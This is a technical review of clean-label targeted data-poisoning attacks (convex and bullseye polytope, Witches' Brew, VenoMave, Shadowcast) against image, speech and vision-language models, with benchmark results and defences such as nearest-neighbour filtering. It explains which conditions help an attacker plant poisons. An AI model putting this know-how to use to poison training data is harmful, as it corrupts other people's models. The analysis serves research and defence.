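The attacker therefore faces a tradeoff, because a wide hull gives the target more room to drift, but a narrow one is more likely to still contain the target after the nonlinear layers. If the hull shrank to a single point at an early block, the poisons and the target would have identical features there, and any later layers would give them all the same output. But early blocks preserve most of an image's detail, so the poison dagger would have to look much like the target kitchen knife, and the limit on pixel changes rules that out.

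That limit also makes an exact mixture at the early blocks unrealistic. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the first group of blocks outputs 64 maps of 32 by 32 values, or 65,536 numbers, while five poisons contain only 15,360 colour values in total. The multi-layer objective can reduce the residuals at each depth but can't be expected to remove them. No theorem establishes how small they must be for the attack to survive retraining, and the justification for the objective is mostly experimental.

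### Results for the two attacks

Zhu and colleagues again used CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.1. When they matched only the final features, almost no attacks succeeded. The attack never worked on ResNet-50, even though the attacker's substitutes included that architecture, and it worked best on ResNet-18, which they did not include. With the multi-layer objective, the attack succeeded more than 60% of the time against each architecture among the substitutes, but still rarely worked on GoogLeNet, which was not among them.

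Aghakhani and colleagues compared convex and bullseye polytope when the victim retrains the whole network, using five poisons, 12 substitutes and 1,500 optimisation steps. In the abstract of their paper, they report that bullseye polytope improves the success rate by 26.75%, which is a difference in percentage points rather than a relative increase.

The 26.75-point lead is an average over eight victims and 50 targets, or 400 trials, so it corresponds to 107 extra successes. The version with three dropout draws achieved this lead. It beat the version with one draw by 8.5 points, so the one-draw version led by about 18 points. The 26.75-point lead isn't directly comparable with the 7.44-point lead for a frozen extractor, because the latter is averaged over the whole course of the optimisation.

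A lead of 107 trials is hard to attribute to chance, even allowing for all eight victims sharing the same poisons for a given target. It is also much larger than the gap with a frozen extractor, where bullseye polytope with three draws led by 10 points after 800 steps. Centring may matter more here because drift can also move the target out of the hull. Fixed coefficients could also help, since convex polytope can satisfy its objective with quite different mixtures at the second and fourth blocks, but bullseye polytope needs the same mixture at every depth, as would happen if the blocks in between acted almost linearly on the poisons.

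Part of the gap may arise because convex polytope, which needs more steps to produce good poisons, had 1,500 here instead of the 4,000 in the main frozen-extractor runs. More steps would have taken a long time, since the reported times work out at about 3.9 seconds per network per step, compared with 0.8 seconds when the extractor was frozen. Bullseye polytope with three draws slowed by a similar factor, from 0.07 to 0.33 seconds. Both attacks probably slowed because they had to process several layers.

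### Why does GoogLeNet resist?

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures on GoogLeNet to its architecture, which differs more from the substitutes' architectures than the other victims' do. GoogLeNet passes its input through filters of several sizes in parallel and joins the results. The poisons may start with a larger residual in GoogLeNet, and training may then move them further out of position around the target.

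For the attack on final features alone, they suggest instead that smaller networks are more susceptible because they are less able to separate the poisons from the target. That fits ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 but not GoogLeNet, which resists the attack despite having roughly half as many parameters as ResNet-18. GoogLeNet's unfamiliar architecture is therefore a better explanation, though one resistant network is weak evidence for a general rule. Matsoukas and colleagues' finding suggests that fine-tuning may also change some architectures at depths where the poisons are more vulnerable. Adding GoogLeNet to the substitutes would help distinguish between these explanations. If the attack then worked, unfamiliarity was the main obstacle, and if it still failed, GoogLeNet's changes during fine-tuning would be the likelier cause.

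### Learning rate and length of training

The victim chooses how long to train and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Most evidence on how these choices affect feature drift comes from research on fine-tuning in general, not on poisoning. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models at a range of learning rates and compared them at equal training loss. Higher rates rotated the features further from their pretrained positions. Within a single update, the rotation grew roughly in proportion to the learning rate, while the reduction in loss grew more slowly. Many small steps therefore reached the same loss with less drift than a few large ones.

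If image classifiers behave the same way, a low learning rate should favour the attacker, because the victim can fit the poisons without moving the features much. Rofin and colleagues also found that drift was fastest at the start of training. Stopping early would then be a poor defence if it relied on drift alone, though it might still help by leaving some poisons misclassified. Longer training fits the poisons more reliably but gives the features more time to move, so its net effect could differ from one victim to another.

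Some victims train the final layer first and then the whole network. This could be the worst choice for security, because the first stage is the frozen-extractor setting in which the attacks work well, and the second may do little to undo their effect. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, this method moved the features far less than ordinary fine-tuning did. However, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, found that training the final layer first only delayed the distortion of the features, which eventually became comparable to that caused by full fine-tuning.

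The two results probably differ because of the task. Boursier and Flammarion studied a small artificial network that had to learn a feature missing from its pretraining, so the first stage could not find the right final layer and the second had to correct that layer. A victim whose pretrained network already separates daggers from kitchen knives is closer to Kumar and colleagues' case, and more exposed to the attack. Boursier and Flammarion also found that the pretrained features barely changed when the inner layers had a much lower learning rate than the final one. A victim who trained this way would be closer to the frozen-extractor setting.

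A victim who uses LoRA, which trains small additions to the network's weights instead of the weights themselves, may fall between one who freezes the network and one who retrains all of it. Xia compared LoRA with full fine-tuning at the same four learning rates. On pet photographs at the highest rate, the attention measure in the last layer fell by 20% with full fine-tuning and by 12% with LoRA. In a separate comparison on satellite pictures, the LoRA model's features also stayed more similar to the pretrained ones, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 1 means identical, against 0.69 for full fine-tuning. Neither measure shows directly whether a target would stay among its poisons, but both suggest that LoRA, while reducing the computation needed for training, could preserve more of the geometry on which the attacks depend.

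## Can the same poisons affect new images of an object, or other kinds of data?

Poisons made from one picture of a car also changed the labels of about a third of the pictures of the car from other angles. When the attacker used five pictures of the car, the share rose to about half, with no extra poisons. A version of bullseye polytope also works against small speech recognition systems, although it alters hundreds of recordings and some of them no longer match their labels.

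An attack tied to one exact image may fail if the knife seller replaces the listing's photograph with one taken from another side or in different light, because the network will give the new picture a different feature vector. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tested how much this matters for *Witches' Brew*, the attack by Geiping and colleagues on networks trained from scratch. That attack alters the poisons until training on them pushes the network's weights in the same direction as training on the mislabelled target would. When Chen and colleagues made poisons from a single view of a car, the attack worked mainly on views from nearby angles.

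### Averaging several pictures

Aghakhani and colleagues adapted bullseye polytope by replacing the target's features with the average features of several pictures of the object. If xₜ¹, …, xₜᴺ are the pictures, their average in substitute network i is

t̄ᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ fᵢ(xₜⁿ),

and the attacker minimises

(1/2m) Σᵢ ‖t̄ᵢ − (1/k) Σⱼ fᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖t̄ᵢ‖²

under the usual limit on pixel changes. With N = 1, this is the single-target objective.

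Let t₁, …, t_N be the feature vectors of the pictures in one network, t̄ their average and q the average of the poisons. Then

(1/N) Σₙ ‖tₙ − q‖² = ‖t̄ − q‖² + (1/N) Σₙ ‖tₙ − t̄‖².

Moving the poisons' average towards t̄ therefore also reduces its average squared distance from the individual pictures. But the attacker can shrink only the first term on the right. The second term is the pictures' spread in feature space, which depends on the object and the network, not on the poisons.

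The victim's classifier determines how much that spread matters. A linear classifier gives picture n the score

s(tₙ) = s(t̄) + w·(tₙ − t̄).

If the average position of an object's pictures has a positive score, at least one of the pictures must have a positive score too, but the others need not. The table shows two knives whose pictures have the same average position, which is also the average of the large triangle of poisons at (0,0), (4,0) and (0,4). The classifier's score is again 4.2 − x − y, and a positive score means "dagger".

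| | Knife that looks similar in every picture | Knife with one edge-on picture |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the pictures | (1, 1), (1.6, 1.4), (1.4, 1.6) | (0.4, 0.6), (0.6, 0.4), (3, 3) |
| Average position | (1.33, 1.33) | (1.33, 1.33) |
| Score of the average | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Scores of the pictures | 2.2, 1.2, 1.2 | 3.2, 3.2, −1.8 |

The attack succeeds on every picture of the first knife but fails on the edge-on picture of the second. The average of an object's pictures thus represents the object well if the pictures lie close together in feature space, or if they differ only in directions that the classifier ignores. If an object looks like two different things from two sides, the average may fall between two clusters, far from any real picture of it.

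Using more pictures also gives a better estimate of the average over all possible views. If the attacker's N pictures are a random sample, the expected squared distance between their average and a new view is V(1 + 1/N), where V is the average squared distance between a view and the average of all views. This is 2V with one picture, 1.2V with five and 1.1V with ten, so most of the benefit comes from the first few pictures.

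An attacker with only one photograph might shift and flip it to make more. Chen and colleagues tried this with the target pictures used for *Witches' Brew*, and the success rate fell. They suggest that the poisons' limited influence went into variations that never occur in photographs of a real object. An attacker would therefore do better to photograph the real object from several sides.

### The car experiment

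Aghakhani and colleagues tested the multi-target attack on the *Multi-View Car Dataset* from EPFL, a Swiss technical university. The dataset contains about 100 pictures of each of 20 cars, taken every three or four degrees as the cars rotated at the 2008 Geneva motor show.

The substitute and victim networks were trained on CIFAR-10, so the researchers shrank the pictures from 376 × 250 pixels to 32 × 32. To avoid counting ordinary mistakes as successful attacks, they used only the 14 cars that the networks already recognised more than 90% of the time, and chose "frog" as the attacker's label because the networks most often misclassified cars as ships.

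For each car, the experiment used five poisons made from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 evenly spaced views and tested them on the remaining views. With five views, the attacker had a picture every 72 degrees, which left about 95 unseen pictures.

With a frozen feature extractor, the multi-image attack succeeded on 49.56% of unseen pictures. This was over 16 percentage points higher than the single-image version, which implies that the latter succeeded about 33% of the time. Aghakhani and colleagues describe single-image attacks as ineffective under realistic variation, but their result suggests that such attacks still work, though less often. With five views, bullseye polytope also outperformed convex polytope by 14 points.

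Some of the unseen pictures are nearly identical to ones the attacker used. When the attacker has five views, ten of the 95 unseen pictures are immediate neighbours of one the attacker used, compared with two of 99 when the attacker has one view. Even if the attack always succeeded on these neighbours, they could explain at most about nine of the 16 points, so the poisons probably also work at angles further away.

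When the victim retrained the whole network, using five views instead of one raised the success rate by 12 points. Surprisingly, the single-image attack did better here than with a frozen extractor, succeeding 51% of the time for bullseye polytope and 34% for convex polytope. The poisons for this setting match the target at several depths of the network, which might make them less dependent on one view, but the experiment didn't test this.

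The experiment provides limited evidence about real listings for two reasons. All the pictures of a car share the same five poisons, so the sample is effectively 14 cars, however many pictures each one has. It is also unclear how many correctly labelled car pictures the victim trained on, which matters because clean pictures close to the target are the main reason the attack fails. Aghakhani and colleagues describe a victim who fine-tunes on the car dataset, but they also say they kept the settings of their main experiment, where the fine-tuning pictures came from CIFAR-10.

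The car pictures also vary mostly in angle, because the camera stood on a tripod while each car turned under the lights of an exhibition hall. The experiment barely tests changes in lighting or place. Chen and colleagues therefore photographed a cup, a computer mouse, a tripod, a laptop and a keyboard from various angles in two scenes with different backgrounds and lighting. They gave the attacker ten pictures of an object from each scene, and the attack succeeded on 54.92% of the remaining pictures. The test pictures came from the same two scenes, however, so the attack may do worse in a place the attacker has never seen.

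Their attack improves on *Witches' Brew* by matching both the direction and the size of the target's effect on the weights. Correctly labelled poisons normally have little effect on training because the network already classifies them well, so matching the direction alone can leave them too weak. On the car dataset, with ten known views per car, the new attack succeeded on an average of 83% of unseen views across four architectures, compared with 64% for the original.

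These rates are much higher than bullseye polytope's, but Chen and colleagues poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 pictures instead of five, and in these tests the attacker knew the victim's architecture. When the attacker used a ResNet-18 and the victim a VGG11, another convolutional network, the rate fell from 90% to 17%. With the two networks swapped, it fell only from 84% to 80%, so the choice of substitute network can matter as much as the number of views.

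### Speech recognition

*VENOMAVE* (Aghakhani, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2020) extends bullseye polytope to speech. The attacker chooses one recording, such as a person saying "three eight two", and wants the trained system to transcribe it as "three nine two".

VenoMave attacks hybrid speech recognition systems, where a neural network estimates which part of which word each short, overlapping frame of sound belongs to. A decoder then finds the most likely sequence of words. To turn "eight" into "nine", the attacker has to change the network's output for a series of frames that need different labels. Averaging the frames into one target would not work, so VenoMave treats each frame as a separate target with its own group of poisons.

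VenoMave's poisons are frames from other recordings that already have the label the attacker wants. The attack alters them until the equally weighted average of their features matches the target frame's features. *A Review of Speech-centric Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2022) explains the attack with the same convex hull argument that applies to images. VenoMave uses more poisons where the target's true label is common in the training data, because the poisons have to outweigh more clean frames.

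Developers usually train speech systems from scratch, so the attacker has no fixed feature space in which to place the poisons. In each round of VenoMave, the attacker therefore trains new substitute networks on the poisoned data, then adjusts the poisons to fit the features those networks learned. With eight substitutes, the attack took about seven rounds and 3.3 hours on average. Repeated training was practical because the substitutes had only about 100,000 parameters each, roughly a hundredth as many as a ResNet-18.

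The main tests used TIDIGITS, a collection of spoken digits, with 30 target recordings. The researchers also tested 15 recordings from Speech Commands, which has 35 words. The last row of the table comes from the version that Aghakhani, Schönherr and colleagues published in 2023.

| Test | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Digits, victim trained with the attacker's settings | 86.7% |
| Digits, different architecture and training settings | 86.7% |
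| Digits, no training speakers in common | 86.7% |
| Digits, target recording played in simulated rooms | 33.3–73.3% |
| Speech Commands | 73.3% |
| Transfer to a system without a separate decoder | 36.4% |

The samples are small, so the 95% Wilson intervals are wide, at 70–95% for 26 successes in 30 trials and 48–89% for 11 in 15. Using several substitute models again helped a great deal, since the success rate with a single one was only 43.3%.

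The speech attack worked just as well when the substitutes shared no training speakers with the victim, whereas the image attacks did much worse without the victim's pretraining photographs. But the digit task is much narrower, with eleven words recorded in quiet surroundings, and the victims in that test were small networks similar to the substitutes. The drop to 36.4% against a differently designed system suggests that unfamiliar architectures are an obstacle in speech too.

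Playing the target recording in a room is the closest equivalent to photographing an object from a new angle. The attacker did not prepare for the echoes, and the attack succeeded less often as they grew longer, but it still worked in at least a third of trials in every simulated room. The poisons were less effective on other recordings of the same speaker. In an early set of experiments, they affected at most about 24% of those recordings on average, even when the attack on the chosen recording had succeeded.

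VenoMave spreads a small amount of altered audio over many recordings. In the digit experiments, it altered about 25 seconds of audio per target, or 0.17% of the training data, across some 388 recordings, or 4.5% of the total. For Speech Commands, it altered an average of about 1,400 recordings per target. A victim who checks whole recordings would therefore have many more chances to notice something wrong than the 0.17% suggests.

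The poisons are also not always clean-label. VenoMave sets no limit on the changes to the audio, and in the poisoned frames the original sound typically had only about 1.6 times the power of the added noise. Aghakhani and colleagues asked 23 people to transcribe some of the poisoned recordings, and the answers matched the original labels 87% of the time. The researchers note that work on image poisoning had no comparable test with people.

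Limiting the noise to 30 decibels above the threshold of hearing halved the success rate to 43.3%, and a limit of 20 decibels reduced it to zero. The 30-decibel limit did not make the words easier to recognise, with listeners' answers matching the labels 85% of the time. The first version of the paper had "clean-label" in its title, but the published version has "targeted" instead.

### Other extensions

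Later attacks on other kinds of data have mostly used simpler methods than surrounding a target. *Clean Label Attacks against SLU Systems* (2024) adapts a backdoor attack, which needs a trigger, to systems that extract the meaning of spoken commands. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) models a clean-label attack as feature collision, with one base recording per poison.

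*Shadowcast* (2024) applies a similar method to vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input. It cites Zhu and colleagues as an inspiration, but it matches each poison to the features of a single picture. Each poison looks like one concept and has a matching caption, but its features resemble those of a picture of another concept. The attack targets a whole concept, so it does not depend on the user submitting one particular image. Matching different poisons to different pictures of the concept can cover clusters that a single average would miss, but it requires more poisons.

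## Do the success rates hold under common test conditions and on newer networks?

The success rates hold only in part. In standardised tests, bullseye polytope succeeds in 86–100% of trials when the attacker has the victim's pretrained network and the victim keeps it frozen. When the attacker makes the poisons on one network and the victim uses another, bullseye polytope succeeds in 8–9% of trials and convex polytope in 0–4%. There seems to be no published test of either attack on vision transformers, self-supervised encoders (which learn from unlabelled pictures) or image-text encoders such as CLIP.

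### Why the early results were hard to compare

Schwarzschild and colleagues built the benchmark in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* because earlier papers had tested their attacks under different conditions. The papers used different optimisers, fine-tuning sets, limits on pixel changes and methods of choosing targets. They also differed in normalisation, which shifts and rescales the colour values before training, and in data augmentation, which randomly shifts and flips training pictures.

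Augmentation can undo a poison. In the two-pixel example, the poison (0.5, 0.54) matches the target's feature of 5.9 in network A. A mirror flip turns the poison into (0.54, 0.5), whose feature is 5.54, close to the base image's 5.5. If the victim randomly flips pictures half the time, the poison therefore works in only half of the cases where it is used in training.

The choice of optimiser can change how the classifier labels a target outside the poisons' hull. The same limit ε can also allow a different visible change depending on whether the attacker applies it before or after normalising the images.

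Two attacks with the same poisoning rate can be very different. Five poisons among 500 pictures, 25 among 2,500 and 500 among 50,000 all make up 1% of the training set, and 10% of one class if there are ten classes of equal size. But an attacker with 500 poisons can alter a hundred times as many pictures as an attacker with five, and the victim has a hundred times as many clean pictures, some of which may lie very close to the target.

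### The benchmark's conditions and results

The benchmark fixes these choices and runs every attack on the same 100 preset trials, each with its own target and base images. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) reran the benchmark's CIFAR-10 test as a baseline for a defence. The attacker uses a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, to make 25 poisons, and can change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The victim then fine-tunes on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 250 per class. The victim uses the attacker's own ResNet-18 in the white-box test and a VGG16 or MobileNetV2, also pretrained on CIFAR-100, in the black-box test.

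Hong and colleagues ran a similar test on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training pictures in 200 classes. The attacker made 250 poisons using a VGG16 and could change each pixel by up to 16 steps, twice the earlier limit. The table gives the success rates against undefended victims.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, white-box | CIFAR-10, black-box | Tiny ImageNet, white-box | Tiny ImageNet, black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
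| Feature collision | 13% | 7% | 79% | 5% |
| Convex polytope | 24% | 4% | 95% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 100% | 8% | 100% | 9% |

The white-box attacks did better on Tiny ImageNet, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the dataset being harder to learn. Schwarzschild and colleagues had seen the same pattern. The looser pixel limit and the number of poisons probably also helped in the rerun. The 250 poisons are only 0.25% of the training set, but they equal half the number of pictures in a class, which is just 500.

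The black-box success rates on CIFAR-10 are even less impressive than they look, because the victim networks labelled only about 68% of ordinary test pictures correctly. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, they would give any particular wrong label to about 3.6% of pictures without poisoning. Convex polytope's 4% is barely above that, and bullseye polytope's 8% is about twice as high. Two backdoor attacks that Hong and colleagues consider unsuccessful in this test scored 3.5% and 7.5%.

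On Tiny ImageNet the victims were even less accurate, at 58%, but their errors were spread over 199 possible wrong labels. The same calculation gives a chance rate of 0.2%, so bullseye polytope's 9% success rate is very probably a real effect, even allowing for mistakes that cluster among similar classes.

### What the gap says about transfer

Bullseye polytope's success rate on CIFAR-10 falls by 92 percentage points when the victim uses a different network from the one used to make the poisons. With 25 pictures to alter and only one network to optimise against, the attack can bring the pictures' average features very close to the target's in that network, but it doesn't optimise for poisons that also work in a VGG16.

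An attack's success against a known network (white-box) is a poor predictor of its success against unseen ones (black-box). On Tiny ImageNet, convex polytope succeeded more often than feature collision against the known network (95% vs. 79%) but less often against unseen ones (0% vs. 5%). On CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope's white-box success rate was four times convex polytope's, but its black-box rate was only four percentage points higher.

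The pretraining images seem to matter a great deal. Hong and colleagues also tested a victim who took a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet instead of CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it on the poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Bullseye polytope's success rate fell from 100% to 4%, apparently with the same poisons. They did not explore the drop because they were trying to make defended models more accurate, but it agrees with Aghakhani and colleagues' finding that both polytope attacks weaken when attacker and victim share no pretraining images.

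The white-box rates apply if the marketplace's employee freezes a popular public network and the competitor guesses which one, while the black-box rates apply if the network was trained privately.

### Is the benchmark unfair to the polytope attacks?

Zhu et al. and Aghakhani et al. could reply that the benchmark doesn't test their attacks as designed. They used 18 substitute networks, while the benchmark's main test uses one. They also let each pixel value change by up to 0.1, or about 25 steps out of 255, which is about three times the benchmark's limit. The benchmark also sets its own number of poisons and training set size.

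The point about substitutes is strong because both attacks rely on fitting many networks at once. When Schwarzschild and colleagues gave convex polytope several substitutes and 50 poisons, its success rate against unseen architectures rose from 8% to 22%. That is about halfway to the 37% that Aghakhani and colleagues measured for the same attack, though the comparison is rough because the two experiments also differed in other ways.

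The points about pixel limits and budgets are weaker. Hong and colleagues thought the benchmark's settings too restrictive, so in their main experiments they doubled the pixel limit to 16 steps and let the attacker poison 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures. Bullseye polytope's black-box rate stayed at 8%, while feature collision and convex polytope both fell to 2.5%. The victims were much more accurate than in the benchmark, at about 92%, which lowers the chance rate to 0.9%. The 8% is therefore better evidence of a real effect than the same figure in the benchmark, but it is still far below the original results.

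Bullseye polytope's own tests support this. With 18 substitutes, its success rate fell by less than ten percentage points when the limit was reduced from about 25 steps to 8. A tight limit can explain some of the benchmark's low rates, but not most of the difference between 8% and 42.5%.

Some of the remaining difference probably comes from conditions that favoured the attacks in the original papers. Six of the eight victims in those papers had architectures that the attacker had also used, but neither of the benchmark's black-box victims did. The original victims had also been pretrained to recognise frogs and ships, which are CIFAR-10 classes. The benchmark's victims were pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trained on the CIFAR-10 classes only during fine-tuning, with 2,500 pictures.

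The benchmark thus gives a fair estimate of success for an attacker with one substitute network, but an underestimate for an attacker with a varied collection of them. Neither set of experiments shows how the better-equipped attacker would do against a victim whose architecture and pretraining images are both unfamiliar, which is the case that best fits the term "black-box".

Hong and colleagues also object that the benchmark's small fine-tuning set produces victims with 60–70% accuracy, when 80–90% is easy to reach on CIFAR-10. A weak model may mislabel the target for reasons unrelated to the poisons. Subtracting the chance rate would help, but it would be better to train each victim on clean data as well and count only the targets that the clean-trained version labels correctly.

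### How much do other test settings matter?

The white-box tests show how much the same attack's success rate can vary. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (*Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, 2022) and Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, 2022) both measured success rates against undefended victims before testing defences. In the table, the first three rows are from Hong and colleagues, the fourth is from Yang and colleagues, and the last is from Liu and colleagues.

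| Poisons / training pictures | Limit on changes | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Bullseye polytope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 / 2,500 | 8 steps per value | 13% | 24% | 100% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 16 steps per value | 68.8% | 12.2% | 100% |
| 500 / 50,000 | Total length of 6.43 | 99% | 16.2% | 100% |
| 500 / 50,000 | 8 steps per value (feature collision: penalty only) | 40% | not tested | 86% |
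| 500 / 50,000 | 16 steps per value | 100% | not tested | 100% |

Feature collision's success rate ranges from 13% to 100%, so a published rate means little without the test settings. How the test limits changes to an image has a large effect. Capping the change to each colour value at 16 steps keeps the total change, measured as the length of the vector p − b, to at most √3072 × 16/255, or 3.48. A limit of 6.43 on the total allows nearly twice that and lets the attacker concentrate the changes on the pixels that matter most.

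Feature collision reached a success rate of 68.8% in one test and 100% in another with the same number of poisons and the same cap, so those two settings don't fully explain the differences in success rates. Details such as the pretrained network, the number of optimisation steps or the choice of targets may be responsible.

Convex polytope did worse with 500 poisons and a looser cap than with 25 and a tight one. One possible reason is that the larger training set contains 20 times as many clean pictures of the target's class. Another is that the attack tends to concentrate its coefficients on a few poisons, so most of the 500 could be contributing almost nothing. Bullseye polytope weights all poisons equally, and its white-box success rate hardly depends on the settings. Its advantage over convex polytope in this setting is therefore much more certain than its five-point lead in the original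 black-box tests.

These tests are an easy case for the attack, however. Liu and colleagues point out that theirs isn't true transfer learning, because the victim pretrains and fine-tunes on the same pictures, and they describe it as a worst case for testing defences. *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini, 2024) uses a more realistic test. The victim pretrains on CINIC-10, which mixes CIFAR-10 pictures with shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes, and fine-tunes on 500 separate CIFAR-10 pictures. But the paper counts only poisons that had already succeeded against an undefended model, so its results don't show how often the attack works in this setting.

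Results also vary when the victim retrains the whole network. Yang and colleagues found that bullseye polytope succeeded on 16 of 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 datasets (80%). Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025) report 46% on CIFAR-10 in *PUREVQ-GAN*. Both groups call their test fine-tuning. The 95% Wilson interval for the first result is 58–92%, so sampling error in that test is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

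Bullseye polytope can occasionally work even when the victim network is trained from scratch. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Tiny ImageNet, it succeeded on four of ten poisoned datasets, though the interval is very wide (17–69%). The result is still surprising because the attacker placed the poisons in a feature space that the victim never started from.

The length of training can also affect success rates. Yang and colleagues found that the success rate of the gradient-matching attack from *Witches' Brew* on networks trained from scratch rose from 25% after 40 passes through the data to 45% after 200. They did not repeat this for the polytope attacks. If longer training also makes those attacks more successful, researchers who shorten training to save time will underestimate the risk to a victim who trains for longer.

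Later papers do not share common test conditions. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, still called for standardised benchmarks. *SoK* (2025), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that they often choose poisoning rates arbitrarily and that many do not report the attack's success rate when no defence is used. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether the defence stopped the attack or the attack never worked.

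### Vision transformers, self-supervised encoders and CLIP

Nearly all the evidence on the polytope attacks comes from convolutional networks trained on labelled pictures, and much of it from 32-by-32-pixel images. The 2025 experiments by Branch and colleagues still used ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Many users now start from encoders trained in other ways, so the lack of direct tests on them is a serious gap.

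The closest evidence for self-supervised encoders comes from *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), in which the attacker wants to lower accuracy on all pictures and has no particular target. The attacker knows the encoder, which was trained by contrastive learning, a method that teaches a network to give two altered versions of the same picture similar features. The victim freezes this encoder and, as in the polytope attacks, trains a linear layer on top.

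The attack used poisons equal to 3% of the training set, with no limit on how they looked. It lowered accuracy by 29.5 percentage points when the victim trained the linear layer on the pretraining dataset, and by 39.4 points when the victim trained it on a new dataset. These poisons were meaningless patterns that anyone could spot. When Lu and colleagues added a penalty to keep the poisons close to real pictures, the drops in accuracy shrank to 2.5 and 4.4 points.

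Working out which features would do the most damage, and then searching for realistic pictures with those features, gave better results. Polytope attacks depend on a similar search, so they could also be weaker on these encoders if the search is difficult. Targeted attacks are easier, though, because moving one picture across the decision boundary takes far less influence than lowering accuracy on thousands of pictures.

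Other recent work on self-supervised encoders deals with backdoors. For example, *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence for pretrained encoders that may contain one. A polytope attack, by contrast, can succeed even when the encoder is clean. The *Shadowcast* experiments on vision-language models did not test whether surrounding a target works better than matching a single picture.

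The hull proposition requires only a linear final layer, which gives some reason to expect the attacks to work on a known encoder of any of these types. Larger pictures should also help the attacker, because a 224-by-224 picture has 49 times as many colour values to adjust as a CIFAR-10 picture, and the number of features to match doesn't grow in proportion.

CLIP compares pictures and captions by the angle between their feature vectors, so a user may scale every vector to length one before training a final layer. The vectors then lie on a sphere, and an average of different points on a sphere falls inside it, so a target can't be in the convex hull of poisons whose features all differ from its own.

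Suppose the poisons are at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) and the target is at (1, 0), all of length one. The poisons' average is (0.6, 0), which points in the same direction as the target but is shorter. A classifier with the score 0.8 − x gives both poisons 0.2 and the target −0.2, which puts the target in a different class from the poisons, so the attack fails.

The guarantee holds again if the final layer has no constant term. Its score is then ax + by, and the two poisons' scores add up to 1.2a. If both scores are positive, then a, which is the target's score, must be positive too. The attacker then only has to match the target's direction. With a constant term, the attacker does better to keep the poisons close together, so that their average is nearly as long as the target's vector. Neither published objective accounts for this, so anyone testing the attacks on CLIP would need to report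 whether the victim rescales the features and whether the final layer has a constant term.

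## Which defences stop these poisons, and at what cost?

When the poisons are few, a victim can stop both polytope attacks by removing training pictures whose labels differ from those of their neighbours in feature space. In tests on CIFAR-10, this also removed about 4% of the clean pictures. Compressing the pictures, or redrawing them with a generative model, also brought bullseye polytope's success rate to zero in two tests out of three, without discarding any pictures. In all these tests, the attackers did not adapt their poisons to the defence.

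Checking images by eye is much less reliable. Han and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels.

### Filtering by nearest neighbours

A poison looks like a dagger, but its feature vector usually lies among those of kitchen knives. Peri and colleagues built a filter called Deep k-NN that uses this mismatch. The victim runs every training picture through the feature extractor and finds the k other pictures with the closest feature vectors. The victim then leaves the picture out of training unless its label is the most common among those neighbours, or tied for most common.

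The choice of k matters because poisons can be each other's neighbours. For example, five poisons labelled "dagger" might lie among pictures of kitchen knives but be closer to one another than to any other picture.

| k | Fellow poisons among the neighbours | Kitchen knives among the neighbours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 1 | The poison stays |
| 8 | 4 | 4 | Tie, so the poison stays |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | The filter removes the poison |
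| 11 | 4 | 7 | The filter removes the poison |

A poison can have at most four other poisons among its 11 neighbours, so at least seven must be other pictures. Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to more than twice the number of poisons. The defence could still fail if those seven pictures included clean daggers or came from several classes, but they found that the neighbours usually came from only two classes, the target's and the poisons', with the target's in the majority.

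The victim has to choose k without knowing how many poisons there are. In ten-class tests, Peri and colleagues got the best results with k between one and two times the number of pictures per class. That advice would fail for the marketplace, which has only two classes of about 1,000 pictures each. With k = 1,999, every picture would have 999 neighbours with its own label and 1,000 with the other, so the filter would remove the entire training set. A k of 51 would remove up to 26 poisons if their other neighbours were all knives.

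The filter also needs enough clean pictures of the target's class to outvote the poisons. It became less reliable when that class had less than about 70% as many pictures as the others. Duplicating its pictures until the classes were equal in size fixed the problem.

### How the filters perform

A simpler filter averages the feature vectors of each class and removes a fixed share of the pictures furthest from that average. Peri and colleagues tested both filters and three other defences on convex polytope. They counted only poison sets that had succeeded against an undefended victim.

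| Defence | Poisons removed | Clean pictures lost | Attacks stopped | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours, k = 50 | 510 of 510 | 4.3% | 100% | 93.9% |
| Distance from class centre | 509 of 510 | 9.1% | 99% | 93.4% |
| One-class SVM | 114 of 510 | 7.1% | 29.9% | 91.7% |
| Random removal | 47 of 510 | 10% | 33.2% | 91.3% |
| Adversarially trained extractor | none | none | 98.6% | 85.2% |

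The one-class SVM draws a boundary around each class's features and removes the pictures outside it. It did no better than random removal, which stopped a third of the attacks even though it removed only about one poison for every two attacks, each of which used five. Convex polytope often relies heavily on a few poisons, so removing one may be enough to make it fail. Some attacks may also have succeeded so narrowly that any change to the training set would have stopped them.

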